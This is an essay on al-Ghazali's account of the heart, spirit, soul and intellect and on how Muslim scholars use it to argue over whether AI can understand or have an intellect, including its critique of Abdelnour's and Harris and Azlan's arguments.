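# Al-Ghazali on the heart, soul and intellect in Muslim debate about machine minds

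## What al-Ghazali means by heart, spirit, soul and intellect

Abu Hamid al-Ghazali (1058–1111) was a Sunni theologian, jurist and Sufi from Tus, in what is now north-eastern Iran, and is still one of the most widely read religious authors in Islam. Muslim writers who debate whether a machine could understand, reason or be conscious often turn to his account of the human being. He held that the thing in a person that knows is a single reality, distinct from any organ, and that the ordinary Arabic words for heart (*qalb*), spirit (*ruh*), soul (*nafs*) and intellect (*'aql*) can all refer to it. Each word also has another meaning, so a writer who quotes him can misread him by assuming the wrong one.

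Al-Ghazali made his name as a professor at the Nizamiyya college in Baghdad. Keshavarzi, Elzamzamy and colleagues (2025) write in *Psychological Themes in Classical Islamic Literature* that he lectured there to more than three hundred students and defended Sunni doctrine for the Seljuk state. During those years he wrote *The Incoherence of the Philosophers*, which attacks twenty theses of the philosophers (*falasifa*), Muslim thinkers in the Aristotelian tradition, above all Ibn Sina (Avicenna). He usually objects that they claim demonstration, a proof that yields certainty, where they have none. According to *The Mind and Heart of al-Ghazali*, he argued, for example, that they could not demonstrate that the soul is a spiritual substance.

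Then he gave up the post. During about ten years of poverty and seclusion, he wrote his main religious work, *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, in forty books. According to Gianotti (2001), in *Al-Ghazâlî's Unspeakable Doctrine of the Soul*, he was aggrieved that scholars were chasing fame and patrons, and that real religious knowledge had died out while Islam flourished as a political power. The *Revival* is a manual for restoring that knowledge. It moves from worship and social life to the vices and then the virtues, and Book 21, *The Marvels of the Heart*, opens the part on vices. Al-Ghazali thought that knowing the heart was the foundation of religion, so he defines his terms there before treating the heart's illnesses.

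### Four words, five meanings

Al-Ghazali begins Book 21 by complaining that few scholars, even among the best, understand these four words well. He thinks most mistakes come from not noticing that people use the same word for different things.

Al-Ghazali says that in the book he will use "heart" to mean a subtle reality (*latifa*) that has some attachment to the physical heart and is what a human being really is. It perceives and knows, and God addresses, commands, reproaches and punishes it. He distinguishes it from the organ that physicians deal with, a pine-cone-shaped lump of flesh on the left side of the chest, with a cavity containing dark blood, which animals and corpses also have. His definition therefore joins knowing to being answerable, though he doesn't argue at this point that the two must go together.

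The passage does not contrast a feeling heart with a reasoning head, as English readers tend to. Nasr and Ogunnaike point out in *The Heart (qalb)* that the Qur'an mostly pairs the heart with verbs of perceiving and understanding. One verse (7:179) speaks of people who have hearts and do not understand with them. Kukkonen (2008), in *The Self as Enemy, the Self as Divine*, adds that al-Ghazali had his own motive for using "heart". The philosophers' word was "soul", and later in his career he preferred Arabic and Islamic vocabulary to terms derived from Greek wherever he could find it.

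"Spirit" also has a medical meaning. Physicians use it for a fine vapour, produced by the heat of the bodily heart, that travels through the arteries and brings every part of the body life and the power to see, hear and smell. Al-Ghazali compares the vapour to a lamp carried around a house, and life to the light that falls on the walls wherever the lamp goes. Spirit in this sense is physical. In its other sense, it is the knowing reality that he also calls the heart. He takes this to be the spirit of Qur'an 17:85, where God tells the Prophet how to answer people who ask about the spirit.

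The everyday meaning of "soul" is moral. Sufis generally use the word for the seat of anger and desire, the root of a person's bad qualities, which they say one must fight and break. A saying of the Prophet calls it a person's worst enemy. But "soul" can also mean the self, which is again the subtle reality, described differently according to its condition. It is the "tranquil soul" of Qur'an 89:27 when it has come to rest under God's command and desire no longer agitates it. The Qur'an invites this soul to return to its Lord, which al-Ghazali remarks that anger and desire could not conceivably do. It is the "blaming soul" while it still struggles against desire and reproaches its owner for falling short. If it stops resisting and does what desire and the devil suggest, it is the soul that "commands to evil", though al-Ghazali allows that this phrase might instead refer simply to anger and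 desire.

He listed several senses of "intellect" in Book 1 of the *Revival*, and he keeps two of them here. It can mean knowledge of how things really are, or the thing that has this knowledge, which is again the heart. This is the only distinction in the passage that he argues for. Every knower, he says, exists in its own right, while knowledge is an attribute present in the knower, and an attribute is not the same as the thing that has it. He then applies this to a saying of the Prophet, that the first thing God created was the intellect. He argues that "intellect" here must mean the knower. Knowledge cannot have been the first created thing, because it is an accident, a property that exists only in something else, and that other thing must have come before it or with it. In the same tradition, God also orders the intellect to come forward and then to go back, and it obeys, but knowledge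 cannot be given orders.

The reasoning is sound, but it establishes only that knowledge needs a bearer. Its premises leave open whether that bearer could be a body.

Al-Ghazali concludes that the four words have five meanings in all. Each word has one meaning of its own: the bodily heart, the bodily spirit, the soul of anger and desire, and knowledge. Each can also mean the subtle reality, which is the fifth meaning. He is correcting scholars he had heard assign some passing thoughts to the intellect and others to the spirit, the heart or the soul, as if these were four separate things within a person. Kukkonen likewise reads the words in this passage as referring to different features of human life, with one principle underlying and coordinating them.

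Book 21 leans clearly toward the view that the human essence is non-bodily, though it contains no proof of this in these pages. Keshavarzi and colleagues translate the key phrase as "a metaphysical, divine, spiritual substance" and explain in a note that al-Ghazali means a created thing with nothing physical about it. The English can mislead, because the Arabic is looser, something like "a subtle thing, lordly and spiritual". Still, their reading has good support elsewhere. In *The Chemistry of Happiness*, his later Persian abridgement of the *Revival*, al-Ghazali describes the human essence as indivisible and immaterial. Kukkonen observes that this was a radical position for a theologian of his school, since most of them took the soul to be a very fine sort of body. Yet Gianotti finds that in his more conventional theological statements al-Ghazali seems to insist that the spirit is material,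 and attributes the conflict to the different kinds of book he was writing.

### The king and his soldiers

Al-Ghazali admits that the connection between the subtle reality and the body it governs baffles most people. He compares it to the relation of an accident to a body, an attribute to the thing that has it, a craftsman to his tool, or an occupant to a place. These comparisons conflict, since an accident perishes with its body, whereas a craftsman can exist without his tool. He does not choose between them. He says that the subtle reality uses the whole body but attaches first to the bodily heart, which serves as its kingdom and its mount, and that this is why the word "heart" came to cover both.

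Al-Ghazali then compares the heart to a king with two armies. (Fazl-ul-Karim's abridged translation, *Revival of Religious Learnings*, calls the king "the soul" because it puts "soul" where al-Ghazali wrote "heart".) The visible army consists of the hands, feet, eyes, ears, tongue and other organs. It cannot disobey the heart, so the eyes open when the heart orders them to. The hidden army includes appetite, which drives a person toward food, and anger, which drives off threats. It also includes the powers that gather information, which are the five senses and five inner powers that al-Ghazali places in the brain. One inner power, at the front, collects the reports of the senses like a postmaster, and another, at the back, stores them like a treasurer, before they finally reach the king.

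Al-Ghazali thus assigns much of what people now call mental life to the heart's soldiers. Sensing, imagining and remembering all take place in bodily organs and serve the heart.

In the city that this king governs, appetite is a(n) plausible liar who collects the provisions and gives poisonous advice, anger is the police, and intellect is the minister. The city does well when the king listens to his minister, uses anger to restrain appetite, and sometimes uses appetite to restrain anger. Al-Ghazali does not want to eliminate either one. In the next book of the *Revival*, which Kukkonen quotes, he writes that a man without desire for food would die, and that one without anger could not defend himself.

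Al-Ghazali retells this picture with the roles changed. In one version, intellect is the king, and anger and appetite are enemies at the frontier. In another, intellect is a huntsman, appetite is his horse and anger is his dog. Intellect can be both the king and the king's minister only if the word has two meanings, and al-Ghazali has already said that it does. The natural reading is that intellect as minister means the knowledge the heart consults, and intellect as king means the heart itself.

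### What animals lack

Al-Ghazali holds that knowledge and will make a human being fit to approach God. Senses, appetite and anger cannot do so, because beasts have them too.

Al-Ghazali uses "knowledge" to mean a grasp of worldly and otherworldly matters, and of intelligible truths, that goes beyond anything the senses supply. He uses "will" more narrowly than "wanting", to mean the wish to do something that arises when a person understands through the intellect how the action will end and what good it holds. This wish may directly oppose appetite. In Fazl-ul-Karim's version, a sick man craves rich food but does not eat it because his intellect forbids it. An animal in his place would have the craving but nothing to oppose it. Knowledge and will are hardly independent marks of the human, since anything that lacked this kind of knowledge would also lack this kind of will.

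Al-Ghazali adds that small children lack both the knowledge and the will that distinguish humans from animals. They acquire them in stages, first learning the elementary truths that everyone comes to know and then gaining knowledge through study and reflection, at which point the child resembles a trained writer. Since an infant already has a human heart, only a capacity for this knowledge and will can separate it from a calf. Al-Ghazali explains human rank by comparing a horse with a donkey. Both can carry loads, but people value the horse for its speed and beauty. Human beings likewise share a great deal with animals, but knowledge sets them apart. Someone who lives only for bodily comfort sinks to the level of the animals, while someone who turns every faculty toward God comes to resemble the angels.

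### Why he will not say what the spirit is

Al-Ghazali says what the subtle reality does, but he declines to say what it is or how it attaches to the bodily heart. He gives two reasons. First, an explanation would belong to the science of unveiling, the direct knowledge of divine things that comes at the end of the Sufi path. The *Revival* is about the science of practice, or how to live so as to reach that knowledge, and for this a reader needs to know the heart's attributes and states but not its essence. Second, an explanation would divulge the secret of the spirit, which al-Ghazali says nobody may discuss because the Prophet did not.

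The precedent is Qur'an 17:85. Gianotti recounts, from the earliest biography of the Prophet, that hostile questioners pressed Muhammad to explain the spirit. He answered with a verse saying that the spirit is "of my Lord's command" and that people have received only a little knowledge, and he added nothing to it. Commentators have disagreed ever since, some taking "spirit" to mean the human soul and others the angel Gabriel. The word for "command" can also mean "affair", and al-Ghazali reads it sometimes one way and sometimes the other.

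Both of al-Ghazali's reasons concern what he may properly write in this book, and neither implies that the matter is unknowable. He says that "most" minds cannot grasp what the spirit really is, which leaves open that some can, and in the last book of the *Revival* he forbids scholars to reveal the secret even if they have come to know it. Gianotti concludes that al-Ghazali believed he did know, and that he scattered hints through the forty books for readers able to follow them. Whether or not Gianotti is right, Book 21 describes the heart by its functions and its standing before God but leaves out the theory of its nature that would explain why only a heart could have them.

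### The terms at work

Suppose a man reads a letter from his brother that accuses him of theft. His eyes take in the marks, and the inner powers in his brain hold them together and match them with words he remembers. Al-Ghazali calls the eyes and these powers soldiers. They can work only because the bodily spirit, a warm vapour, carries life and sight to them from the physical heart. The heart in al-Ghazali's technical sense is what understands the accusation. The man's grasp of what the sentence means, and his knowledge that it is false, are intellect in the sense of knowledge.

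Suppose a man receives a letter that angers him, and he wants to write back something unforgivable. That impulse comes from the soul in the Sufis' sense, the seat of anger and desire. But he can also see how the quarrel would end, and this makes him want to keep quiet. Al-Ghazali calls this second desire will in the strict sense. The man's hand, one of the heart's visible soldiers, obeys and stays off the pen. "Soul" can also mean the man's self, which has different names depending on how he responds to the anger. It is the blaming soul if the anger is still pushing him and he reproaches himself for it, the tranquil soul if the anger has lost its hold on him, and the soul that commands to evil if he gives in and writes the letter.

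Al-Ghazali can use "heart", "spirit", "soul" or "intellect" for the same thing, the only part of a person that knows and has to answer to God for what that person does.

### Two doubtful treatises

Readers who want a fuller psychology than Book 21 provides often turn to two other works attributed to al-Ghazali, *al-Risala al-laduniyya* (on knowledge that comes directly from God) and *Ma'arij al-quds* ("The Jerusalem Ascent"). Scholars have doubted that he wrote either. Kukkonen reports that some doubt his authorship of *Ma'arij al-quds* partly because it keeps the philosophers' term "soul", whereas al-Ghazali prefers "heart" in the *Revival*. Frank Griffel, a specialist on al-Ghazali, defended the attribution in 2004, arguing in part that al-Ghazali was never systematic about expressing Greek psychology in Islamic terms. This is a fair reply to the objection about vocabulary, but it does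 little to prove that al-Ghazali wrote the work.

The dispute over authorship makes little difference to the definitions above, because the *Revival* is certainly al-Ghazali's and *Ma'arij al-quds* has the same scheme of words and meanings. It matters more to anyone who wants to attribute to al-Ghazali a long argument, in the manner of Ibn Sina, that whatever knows must be immaterial. Kukkonen draws on *Ma'arij al-quds* to set out such an argument. A modern author who relies only on that treatise or on *al-Risala al-laduniyya* may be quoting someone else.

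## The argument that a machine without a heart cannot understand

Some Muslim critics of AI argue that a machine understands nothing because it has no heart. Their idea of a knowing heart comes from the Qur'an and from Book 21 of the *Revival*, where al-Ghazali defines the heart and then explains how it gains knowledge.

### The heart as a mirror

Al-Ghazali distinguishes the heart, the real nature of the thing known, and the image of that nature in the heart, which is the knowledge. They correspond to the mirror, the tree and the image when a man sees a tree in a mirror. The thing itself stays outside the heart, so a man who knows what fire is has only its likeness in him.

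Al-Ghazali thinks the heart is naturally fit to receive the image of everything, so if someone fails to know a truth, something must have gone wrong. Four of the five causes he lists are explained here by his comparison of the heart to a mirror. The mirror may be badly made, like the heart of a young child. It may be dirty, as sin dirties a heart until repentance and good deeds clean it. It may face the wrong way, like the heart of someone who thinks only about worldly business and so never learns much about God. Something may also stand in front of it, as the beliefs people absorb in childhood and hold on trust keep out any truth that conflicts with them.

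The last cause is ignorance of where to turn the mirror, which al-Ghazali treats as a failure of method. He says new knowledge comes from joining two things a person already knows in the right way, just as a foal comes from a stallion and a mare, not from a donkey and a camel. A student who doesn't know which two things to join will miss the conclusion, however pure his heart. The heart therefore does ordinary reasoning as well as receiving spiritual insight.

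### Streams and a spring

Knowledge reaches the heart through study or through inspiration (*ilham*), which comes without effort and without the person knowing how. Prophets also receive revelation, which an angel brings. Kigar's *Ghazālī's Wondrous Plays of the Heart* translates a passage in which al-Ghazali compares the heart to a basin dug in the ground. One can fill the basin from streams on the surface, or dam the streams and dig down until purer and more plentiful water rises from below. The streams are the five senses, and digging means withdrawing from the world and clearing away the veils over the heart.

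Al-Ghazali considers the objection that knowledge cannot arise in a heart that has none. He answers that God has recorded everything that will happen until the Resurrection on a Preserved Tablet. When the veil between the Tablet and the heart lifts, the heart reflects what is written there. The Sufi who hopes for this sits alone and repeats the name of God until his tongue stops and his heart continues. Eventually the form of the word disappears from his heart and only its meaning remains. Al-Ghazali warns that the method is slow and can damage health, and that nobody can force the result.

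Al-Ghazali does not dismiss what people learn in other ways. Suppose Zayd is at home. One man believes it because someone he trusts told him, another because he hears Zayd's voice through the wall, and a third because he has gone in and seen him. Ordinary believers know God in the first way, scholars who have some proof in the second, and the friends of God in the third. Al-Ghazali says even belief from hearsay can be enough for salvation, although hearsay can be wrong.

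### Abdelnour's argument

Mohammed Gamal Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, complains that Muslim discussion of AI has dwelt on the mind and neglected the heart. Abdelnour is a theologian at al-Azhar University and the Oxford Centre for Muslim-Christian Studies, and by AI he mostly means generative systems such as language models. His argument about the heart occupies a single paragraph:

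1. Understanding is an act of the heart.
2. An AI system has no heart.
3. Therefore an AI system is "ontologically incapable of true understanding", even if it mimics intellectual functions.

He supports the first premise by quoting Qur'an 7:179, on people who have hearts but do not understand with them, and by appealing to al-Ghazali. His source for al-Ghazali here is his own 2022 book, *The Higher Objectives of Islamic Theology*. He cites the *Revival* directly elsewhere in the article, on sincerity in worship and hidden idolatry.

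Abdelnour's summary departs from al-Ghazali in two places. He calls the heart "the organ upon which divine knowledge is inscribed", whereas al-Ghazali set the organ aside at the start of Book 21. The second premise has to be about the subtle reality, because it is trivially true that a computer lacks the organ. Abdelnour also contrasts the heart with the mind, writing that the Qur'an attributes understanding to the *qalb* and not to the *'aql*. For al-Ghazali these can be two names for the same thing, so he would not have recognised the move "from minds to hearts" in Abdelnour's subtitle.

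The argument is also a small part of Abdelnour's aim. His main concern is the people who use AI. He quotes Qur'an 13:11, that God does not change a people's condition until they change what is in themselves, and asks users to consider what they lose when a machine thinks for them. The Qur'an repeatedly tells people to reflect and reason, and Abdelnour regards this as a form of worship, so handing it to a machine may do spiritual harm. This advice doesn't depend on his conclusion about machines, because a student who lets a chatbot do all his thinking loses the same practice whether or not the chatbot understands anything.

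### How much understanding belongs to the heart?

The first premise is too weak. Even if people understand with their hearts, there may be other ways to understand, just as a saw can cut even though people cut with knives. The argument needs the claim that *only* a heart can understand.

Al-Ghazali can supply the premise that understanding requires a heart, since for him the heart is the thing in a person that knows. But he applies this to every kind of knowledge. In Book 21 he divides the heart's knowledge into truths that a child has without knowing where they came from, such as that one person cannot be in two places at once, and truths that people acquire. Some acquired knowledge concerns God and the heart. The rest is worldly, and his examples include medicine, mathematics and geometry. The argument therefore implies that a machine without a heart does not know any arithmetic.

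Abdelnour could accept that. A pocket calculator displays 12 when someone adds 7 and 5, and many people who have never heard of al-Ghazali would say that only the person knows the sum. The difficulty comes with systems that do more. Teachers judge whether a student understands a proof by asking her to explain it, find a mistake in it and use the idea on a new problem. If a machine could do all this and still not understand, because it had no heart, the conclusion that machines cannot understand would imply nothing about what they can do. Someone who wanted to keep AI from interpreting the Qur'an, for example, could not use that conclusion to argue that the interpretations would be bad.

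Perhaps Abdelnour means something narrower. He grants that AI increasingly mirrors and even surpasses human cognitive abilities, but says it lacks consciousness, moral depth and spiritual intentionality. The verse fits this reading better. The people in it can presumably count their money and follow a conversation, but they fail to grasp God's message. Al-Ghazali likewise remarks that experts in medicine or geometry are mostly ignorant of the religious sciences, and he quotes Ali, the Prophet's cousin and son-in-law, comparing this world and the next to two wives of the same man.

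On the narrower reading, the argument shows at most that a machine cannot know God as a believer or a saint does. It leaves open whether a machine can understand a tax form or a legal ruling. "True understanding" could mean this knowledge of God or understanding in general, and Abdelnour's argument looks stronger than it is if the reader accepts the premise in the narrow sense and the conclusion in the broad one.

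### Does a machine lack a heart?

Abdelnour does not argue separately for the second premise. Many readers will think it needs no argument because people make machines, but al-Ghazali holds that the human heart is also created, so the difference would have to lie in who made the machine or what it is made of. The material is a poor guide, because in Qur'an 7:179 jinn as well as humans have hearts that do not understand, and according to other verses God created the jinn from fire. A heart therefore need not come with flesh and blood, though this is hardly evidence that a computer has one.

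Abdelnour also writes that AI works by statistical pattern recognition, without consciousness or intentionality. The claim that it lacks consciousness is close to what he needs to prove. The mechanism alone cannot settle the matter for a follower of al-Ghazali, who assigned sensing, imagining and remembering to bodily organs. An anatomist who traced all those processes in a man would never find the subtle reality, but al-Ghazali would not conclude that the man lacked it.

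Al-Ghazali's comparison of the heart to a mirror doesn't support this argument either. A glass mirror holds an image of fire and knows nothing, so something about the heart must make the image in it knowledge. Al-Ghazali takes this for granted in the comparison, and in Book 21 he refuses to say what the heart is. A computer also stores likenesses of things, and anyone who claims that these are not knowledge needs a reason that the comparison doesn't give.

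A better basis is Qur'an 33:72, which al-Ghazali quotes just after the five hindrances. In the verse, God offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it out of fear, and man accepts it. Al-Ghazali infers that the human heart has an attribute that the heavens, the earth and the mountains lack, and he identifies the trust as the knowledge of God and of his unity. A machine is made of the same earth, so the inference may apply to it too. But the trust is only the knowledge of God, so the verse supports only the narrow version of Abdelnour's argument. The verse also describes a past event, whereas "incapable" is a claim about what could ever happen. That claim is harder to defend for a theologian who thought God could give knowledge to matter if he chose.

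A believer could still reasonably say that a heart is a gift from God, that no scripture mentions his giving one to a machine, and that nobody should assume he has. This may be enough for some practical purposes. Abdelnour argues, for instance, that an AI cannot lead the prayer, because the person who leads it must have intention, consciousness of God and humility. A congregation with no reason to think a machine has these qualities could refuse to pray behind it without proving that it could never have them.

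### Chaudhary's wider objection

Yaqub Chaudhary is the most critical of AI among the Muslim scholars in Abdelnour's survey of work on the subject. He has a doctorate in physics and was a research fellow at Cambridge Muslim College. According to AI and Faith, which interviewed him, he studies how AI and neuroscience relate to Islamic ideas of mind, knowledge and consciousness.

Chaudhary's main worry is what he calls artificialisation. Chaudhary (2020) discusses it in relation to both mind and world, and covers AI and augmented reality, which lays digital images over what a person sees. His chapter *Islam and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats AI both as a scientific attempt to understand human intelligence and as a business that exploits it for commercial or political ends. According to Abdelnour's summary of the chapter, Chaudhary argues that AI grew out of a materialist view of the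 world, that it reduces sacred and intelligible truths to measurable data, and that people may come to rely on algorithms where they should rely on God. He accepts a few limited uses, such as tools for reciting the Qur'an.

None of these steps depends on al-Ghazali. Abdelnour presents Chaudhary as drawing on Islamic metaphysics in general, and a Muslim who rejected al-Ghazali's account of the heart could make the same objection. The objection also doesn't require a proof that machines lack understanding. In a 2024 essay for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhary writes that a conversational system can give intelligible replies as long as it can maintain "the illusion of having a mind". Calling it an illusion assumes there is no mind there. But his worry about reliance would remain if he were wrong about this, and might be more serious, since people would probably find it easier to defer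 to a machine that did understand them.

### Should Muslims defend human uniqueness here?

Abdelnour discusses two other Muslim writers who doubt that understanding or intelligence is the right thing to defend. Yusuf Çelik, who draws on the mystic Ibn al-'Arabi (d. 1240), expects AI to surpass human beings in intelligence and power. He thinks humans are distinctive in how they respond to God's love, through vulnerability, moral struggle, and qualities such as mercy and forgiveness. Shoaib Malik treats AI as an intellectual provocation. He is willing to consider an "iMufti", an AI that would contribute to Islamic legal opinion, and thinks such systems could enrich Islamic law if scholars managed them critically.

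Çelik's position suggests a serious criticism of the argument from the heart. Someone who bases human dignity on an ability will be tempted, whenever a machine acquires it, to say that the machine's version is not the true one. Abdelnour's use of the word "true" in his conclusion raises this suspicion. He might reply that al-Ghazali tied human rank to the heart some nine centuries ago, long before computers, so the idea can hardly be a defensive reaction to machines. That is a fair defense of the account of human beings, but the premise that machines have no heart is new, and Abdelnour has to defend it on its own merits.

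Abdelnour (2026) gives a better reply in *Yapay Zekâ ve İnanç* ("Artificial Intelligence and Faith"), an article published in Turkish that September. He imagines someone who has lost a parent or begun to doubt his faith and goes to an imam. A machine can imitate the language of empathy, he writes, but it cannot experience grief, mortality or repentance as a human being does. He also asks who will answer for a fatwa, a scholar's opinion on a question of Islamic law, if the advice does harm. In his view, people can delegate tasks but not their moral accountability before God. He allows that an AI may one day seem more knowledgeable than any individual human, but says that knowledge alone would not give it moral authority.

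This argument about accountability does not depend on the claim that machines cannot understand. It also draws on the other half of al-Ghazali's definition, that the heart is answerable to God. Suppose a scholar asks an AI about a divorce and passes its answer on to the couple. Even if the AI understood every word of the case, the scholar would still have to answer to God for the advice, and he could not excuse himself by saying the machine knew more law than he did.

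## The argument that computation is not intellect

Whether a machine could have an intellect depends partly on what "intellect" means. Al-Ghazali distinguishes four meanings of *'aql* (intellect) in the last section of Book 1 of the *Revival*, which Nabih Amin Faris translated into English as *Ihya' 'Uloom al-Din*.

### Four senses of "intellect"

The basic sense of intellect is an innate capacity that sets human beings apart from other animals and prepares them to understand the theoretical sciences. Al-Ghazali takes this definition from al-Muhasibi, a ninth-century Sufi, and compares the capacity to a light cast into the heart. People have it even when they are asleep and before they have learned anything.

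"Intellect" can also mean self-evident knowledge, such as the knowledge that two is more than one. Such knowledge appears even in small children. Some theologians had defined intellect as this knowledge alone. Al-Ghazali agrees that it deserves the name but says they were wrong to deny the capacity behind it. People also use the word for knowledge gained from experience, as when they call a man intelligent because he has learned a good deal from life. Finally, they use it for self-restraint, the power to see where an action will lead and therefore resist an appetite for immediate pleasure.

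Al-Ghazali says the other three depend on the capacity. Self-evident knowledge comes directly from it, experience requires both, and self-restraint is the final result. People are born with the capacity and the self-evident knowledge, and acquire the rest. They differ in all of these except self-evident knowledge. A physician, for example, may find it easier to give up harmful food than a man of equal intellect who also believes it is harmful, because the physician knows more about what it does.

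### The man, the donkey and the lifeless thing

According to al-Ghazali, nobody disputes that self-evident knowledge, experience and self-restraint exist, so only the capacity for knowledge needs defending. Someone might claim that a man and a donkey have the same natural equipment and differ only because God regularly puts knowledge into the man. Al-Ghazali replies that one could equally claim that a donkey is no more alive than a stone, and that God produces each of its movements in the order in which they occur.

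Al-Ghazali expects his readers to find this absurd. They think a donkey moves as it does because it is alive, so they should also accept that a man can learn geometry because he has a capacity the donkey lacks. Similarly, a mirror reflects because of its polish, and an eye sees because it has features that a forehead does not. The argument works only on someone who already believes life is a real property of the donkey. It also doesn't show that the capacity is non-bodily, since a mirror's polish is physical.

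Al-Ghazali raises the possibility of a lifeless donkey that makes all the right movements, but he rejects it as an account of donkeys. A critic of AI could borrow the example to argue that a machine could give all the right answers without having an intellect. Al-Ghazali, however, reasons from a steady difference in what things do to a difference in what they are. By that reasoning, a language model has some property that a stone lacks, because it answers questions its makers never thought of and a stone does not. His comparison can't settle whether that property is an intellect or just a clever arrangement of parts.

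### Intelligence and aeroplanes

Harris and Azlan (2025), in *The Question of Intelligence in the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that no machine can have an intellect. They work at a centre for Islamic studies at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia, and they rely on the Malaysian philosopher Syed Muhammad Naquib al-Attas (born 1931) as well as al-Ghazali. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

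1. The intellect is a spiritual substance, distinct from the brain, and is the essence of a human being.
2. The intellect grasps universals, which are what all members of a kind have in common, and it forms meanings.
3. A machine is a physical thing that only collects and processes information.
4. Therefore a machine has no intellect, and people call it intelligent only as a metaphor.
5. Therefore artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible.

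The first premise draws on both al-Attas and the passage in Book 21 where al-Ghazali gives a single reality four names. The second comes from al-Attas, who writes that an intelligent being must be able "to apprehend the meaning of the universals" and to express meaning in language. The argument therefore relies on al-Ghazali for its claim about what the intellect is, and mostly on al-Attas for its claim about what a machine cannot do. Al-Ghazali's account of universals, in the *Incoherence*, is less useful to the argument.

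Harris and Azlan illustrate the fourth step with an aeroplane. A bird flies by its own will, whereas an aeroplane needs a pilot, equipment and fuel, so they think that "flying" applies to the aeroplane only in a borrowed sense. Most people would say that aeroplanes literally fly. The differences Harris and Azlan mention also concern control more than flight, since a drone on autopilot stays in the air just as a piloted plane does. They still have a point, because nobody thinks an aeroplane wants to reach its destination.

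An aeroplane flies faster than any bird. If machine intelligence is to human intelligence as aeroplanes are to birds, machines may well outdo people at much of what people use their intelligence for. Many people use "AGI" to mean machines that can do this. Harris and Azlan report two definitions. The philosopher John Searle described "strong AI" as a programmed computer with a mind in the same sense in which human beings have minds. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, means an AI that can perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Harris and Azlan point out that "perform" does not imply reason or consciousness. If their argument works, it rules out AGI in Searle's sense, but it gives no reason to doubt that someone could build AGI in Suleyman's sense.

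Al-Ghazali was more willing to accept borrowed senses of a word. He thought that *'aql* probably originally meant the innate capacity, and that people later used it metaphorically for the knowledge that this capacity produces. He did not conclude that this made the knowledge less real.

### What revelation is supposed to establish

Harris and Azlan say that the senses and unaided reason can give only conjectures about the nature of the intellect, and that certainty has to come from revelation, which reason can then confirm and observation can support. They quote Qur'an 22:46, which says that eyes do not go blind, but the hearts within people's breasts do. Al-Ghazali quotes the same verse in Book 1 to distinguish insight from eyesight. The verse does not say what a heart is made of, so a reader needs further interpretation to conclude that it is a spiritual substance.

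That interpretation gives Muslims who accept it a reason to believe the first premise, and no experiment could overturn that reason. But the premise is about human beings, so it leaves open whether something else could do the same work in another way, as Abdelnour's first premise does. Harris and Azlan also call the intellect unique to humans, but al-Ghazali quotes a saying of the Prophet that the angels obey God through their intellect.

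Their account of the intellect and the brain is hard to make consistent. They deny that the two exist independently and say that each needs the other to function, but they also say that the intellect survives the death of the body. Perhaps they mean that it survives but cannot do its ordinary thinking without a brain. In that case the brain is, in their word, a "container" for something spiritual, and they need to explain why a computer could never be one. They would presumably answer that God gives an intellect only to certain creatures, which is a claim about what God has chosen to do, not about the limits of computation.

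### The alleged dead end

In their June 2025 article, Harris and Azlan also make the testable claim that AI has been unable to generalise, explain, reason, adapt or carry its reasoning from one domain to another. They say researchers have failed to overcome such obstacles for seven decades, and conclude that the field has "hit a dead end".

In November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, solved a problem that had been open for decades. Given a list of towns and the price of laying a cable between each pair, the task is to find the cheapest network that connects them all, in a time that grows only in proportion to the size of the list. Earlier methods either came extremely close to this speed or reached it only by making random choices. Khanna, Putterman and Song write that the AI model 6.2 Astra generated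 their main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked the argument and made it simpler and clearer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement and adds that his wife had spent about two years on the problem.

Aaronson also reports that on the same day Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released AI proofs of Valiant's conjecture. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The proofs show that there is no efficient way to calculate the permanent by adding and multiplying, as there is for the determinant. Both proofs came with versions that a computer can check line by line. Two weeks earlier, an AI had proved a conjecture that Aaronson posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture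 proved! (By AI, of course)* that the result rules out one class of problems on which quantum computers might have been much faster than ordinary ones.

So Harris and Azlan were wrong that AI cannot reason. They were also wrong about generalising, at least in mathematics, since the models had no existing solutions to copy. These results are weaker evidence about moving between domains, because all of them are mathematical. Even so, the field had plainly not reached a dead end. Seven decades of failure were poor evidence that it had, since the same inference would have been wrong about the spanning-tree problem, which has now been solved.

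These proofs do not refute the claim from revelation. None of them shows that a model has a spiritual substance or is aware of what it proves, and Harris and Azlan can still call all of it simulation. But they lose the support they claimed from observation, because they had presented the failures of AI as evidence that the intellect is spiritual. If a machine's failure to reason supported their view, its success must count against that view to some extent. They could reply that performance was never relevant, but then they should not have used the failures as evidence.

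The results also make it harder to say what is missing from a machine's handling of universals. A theorem about spanning trees covers every possible network, including ones that nobody will ever build. Harris and Azlan could say that the model only arranged the symbols for "every network", and that nobody grasped their meaning until the three authors read the argument. This position is coherent, but it implies that grasping a universal need not affect what something can do, so they could not support it by pointing to tasks that machines fail at.

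Arrozy and Zarman, in *Philosophical Underpinnings of Artificial Intelligence and the Concept of the Human Soul in Islam* (2024), face a similar difficulty. They take their account of the soul from al-Attas, not al-Ghazali, and hold that the intelligible forms in the soul are non-physical. They think this can explain why current AI lacks understanding. One sign they give is that it lacks abduction, the leap from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. But finding the main ideas for a long-sought algorithm looks much like such a leap. Another sign is that image changes a person would hardly notice can make an AI system misidentify what the image shows. Al-Ghazali would not have found this decisive, because he assigned sight to the bodily organs that serve the heart.

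### Machine learning as the blaming soul

Ningrum, Mualim and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Al-Ghazali's Perspective*, concede more to machines. They compare AI with the "rational soul" (*al-nafs al-natiqa*), the philosophers' term for the part of a person that reasons, and grant that AI can imitate some of its functions, such as learning and solving problems. They deny that AI has consciousness, intuition, a grasp of meaning or an inborn inclination toward good. They mostly assert these differences, giving as their reason that AI runs on algorithms and data. Elsewhere they compare the human spirit to a computer's operating system and human talents to its application programs, which does little to support their distinction between people and machines.

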